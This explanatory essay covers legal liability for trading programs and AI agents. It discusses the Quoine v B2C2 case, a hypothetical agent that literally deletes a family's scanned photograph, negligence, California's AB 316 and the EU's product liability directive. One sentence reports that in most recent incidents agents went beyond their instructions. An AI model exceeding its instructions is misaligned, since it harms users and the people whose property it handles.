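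Boonen's program calculated its prices from the best 20 orders on the exchange. It would have stopped working if there were too few orders, so Boonen gave it a fallback price for selling ether. After trying higher figures, he set this price at 10 bitcoin per ether, compared with a market rate of about 0.04.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make a matching change to its own market-making program, which then stopped placing new orders. By 19 April few orders were left. Quoine's software calculated from the remaining orders that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The best available price was soon B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

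Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Under Quoine's terms, a completed order was irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had bought by mistake.

Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. Equity, the part of the law that judges developed to prevent unfair results, has a more flexible rule. It can apply if the other side only ought to have known of the mistake, provided that side also behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what a party knew, but no person on either side was aware of these trades when they happened.

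Four of the five judges looked instead at what the programmer knew. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the reasons for a program's output lay in the mind of whoever wrote it. The majority asked whether, at any time from writing the program until the trades took place, Boonen knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from such a mistake.

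The majority found that Boonen did not know of the customers' mistake. He had thought sales at that price unlikely and had chosen it mainly to keep his program running and protect his firm. To know of the mistake, he would have had to foresee the whole chain of events that began with Quoine's oversight. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about the circumstances, not about a term of the contract, because they had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract, although it won on a separate claim about whether it held the bitcoin in trust.

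Quoine urged the judges to imagine what the traders would have agreed to if they had met in person. The majority called this artificial because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and hadn't reserved any right to review the results.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades under the rule from equity. He objected that the majority's test was almost impossible to pass, because a programmer would have to foresee the particular error or believe that any sale at that price must be an error. Mance preferred to ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen in effect answered that question the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown. Nobody had suggested that cancelling the trades would harm a third party. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote. He didn't think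 Quoine's carelessness was decisive, since the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

The majority answered that the email showed only what Boonen knew after the trades. If anything, his surprise suggested he had not planned to exploit such an error.

Mance's result seems fairer on these facts, because B2C2 received a windfall that it could have returned. But the majority's rule is more predictable. A mistake is easy to recognize at 250 times the market price, but courts that followed Mance would also have to decide whether trades at three times the price were mistakes. Quoine could have protected itself with a clear term in its contract. It had posted a warning online that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the warning was not part of the contract.

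The majority's method would be hard to apply to a language model. Boonen chose the number 10, so the judges could ask him why. If an operator tells an AI agent to "keep our sell orders going" and the agent picks the number, there is no programmer whose reasons a court can examine. The court could look at what the operator knew when writing the instruction and anything they learned before the trade. An operator who never read the agent's log might then be in a better position than one who did. Singapore's courts limit this advantage by treating people who deliberately avoid learning the obvious as if they knew it. The problem hardly arises under Mance's test, which depends on what a reasonable trader would have thought.

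### Suing over the draft horses

Most losses caused by agents will not involve a contract between two programs. Suppose a US museum scans a family's glass negatives for a fee. An archivist there tells an AI agent to "delete every file with 'draft' in its name", and the agent permanently deletes the scan named "Draft horses, 1911". The negative has since broken and the museum has no backup, so the family pays $6,000 to have the picture restored from a faded print. One developer supplied both the model and the harness.

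| Claim | What the family must show | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, against the museum or the developer | Someone failed to take reasonable care | The agent did what its operator asked |
| Defective design, against the developer | A safer design was practical | Customers want precise obedience |
| Failure to warn, against the developer | The developer did not explain a risk that it should have | The release notes called the model literal |
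| Breach of contract, against the museum | The museum broke its promise to look after the scan | The contract limits what the museum owes |

California's negligence rule makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill", and takes account of carelessness by the injured person, as the California Legislature (2025) summarizes it. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a person is careless for skipping a precaution if

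B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of a loss without it and L the size of the loss.

If one cleanup request in 10,000 destroys something worth $6,000, the expected loss (P × L) is 60 cents per request. Keeping deleted files in a holding folder for a month might cost the developer a cent, so leaving out the folder looks careless. Checking the list of files by hand might take the archivist ten minutes, worth $5, which is more than the check would save on an average request. But this archivist knew that the drive held customers' only copies. If that raises the chance of a serious loss to one in 500, P × L becomes $12 and the archivist should have checked. Courts seldom have such figures, but the calculation shows how a deletion can be the developer's fault alone or the fault of both, depending on what the archivist knew.

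If the archivist was careless, the museum has to pay as the employer. The museum may also have been careless, since it kept no backup. A jury could divide the fault between the museum and the developer by percentage, as the Cali jury did with three companies. The family might still lose its negligence claim. Many US courts don't allow such claims for purely financial losses, and courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

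### California bars one excuse

The manufacturer of the self-adjusting lift in Matthias's example argued that the machine had changed itself after leaving the factory. California restricted such arguments with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule could apply to a developer, a deployer or an operator.

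The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted. It doesn't make anyone automatically liable, so the family would still have to prove its case. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and how far others were at fault. The lift's manufacturer could therefore still argue that nobody could have predicted what the lift would learn.

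AB 316 would make little difference to the draft-horses case. The developer can argue that its agent obeyed the archivist and that the archivist was therefore at fault. The statute doesn't prohibit that argument, and the developer doesn't need to argue that the agent acted by itself. The law should matter more when an agent goes beyond its instructions, as agents did in most of the incidents since December 2025.

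### Is literal obedience a defect?

Product liability focuses on the product rather than people's conduct. In many US states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without that change.

The family could argue that the model should have noticed that "Draft horses, 1911" looked like a title. The developer would reply that many customers want a model to follow their exact words, and that a model that guesses more will make other mistakes. A court might find that hard to decide. The family has a better argument about the permanent deletion, because a holding folder would have saved the picture and the model could still have followed customers' exact words.

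The developer's warning that the model takes instructions literally may also be a weak defense. It is too general to alert an archivist that a deletion will be permanent, and the family never saw it. US courts also often hold that a warning does not excuse a manufacturer from adopting a safer design when it reasonably could have. Jeppesen's manual did not protect it from the Cali jury either.

The family would first have to persuade the court that the agent is a product. US courts have often treated software as a service or as information, which these rules don't cover. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app to go ahead, but that early ruling didn't decide whether the design was defective.

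### Europe's new rules

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive, which didn't mention software, continues to cover earlier products. The new directive exempts free, open-source software that isn't developed or supplied commercially.

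Under the directive, people who suffer harm have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. People can obviously be expected to give short, careless instructions, so a developer could not defeat a claim simply by showing that the archivist typed the words.

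The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer fails to do so. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A developer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

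If the museum were in an EU country and had acquired the agent after the deadline, the family might have a claim under the directive, which covers the destruction of data that people don't use professionally. A family photograph fits that description, although a court might have to consider that the museum was handling the file as a business. If the claim succeeded, the developer would have to pay the family in full, even though the archivist was careless, and could then try to recover a share from the museum under national law.

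The museum could not use the directive for its own lost scans, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes data used for professional purposes. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped similar organisations by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission published it in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims that depend on someone's carelessness.

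### What the small print moves to the user

The developer's terms may shift much of the loss to its customer before any dispute reaches a court. Desai and Riedl expect the terms for AI agents to resemble those for other software, which disclaim any guarantee that the product will work perfectly. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for individuals, a typical example, offered the service "as is", with an instruction to check its output, and limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or the fees paid in the previous 12 months.

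Suppose the museum agreed to similar terms and pays $50 a month for its agent. If it has to pay the family $6,000, it can recover at most $600 from the developer under the contract, even if the developer was mostly to blame. Some business contracts also require the customer to reimburse the developer for claims by outsiders.

These terms don't bind the family, who never agreed to them. In the EU, a developer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit what it owes an injured person under the new directive. US courts can also refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, though business customers usually find it harder to persuade them than consumers do. A term must also be part of the contract to apply, and Quoine's warning about aberrant prices was not.

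A contract can also give the customer some of the protection that the law of agency gives a human assistant's employer. The museum could ask the developer to promise that the agent will list the files before any bulk deletion and keep deleted files for 30 days. If the developer broke that promise, the museum would not have to prove that anyone was careless or that literal obedience was a defect. The museum would still need the developer to accept a higher limit on damages, which large customers can often negotiate but small museums usually can't.
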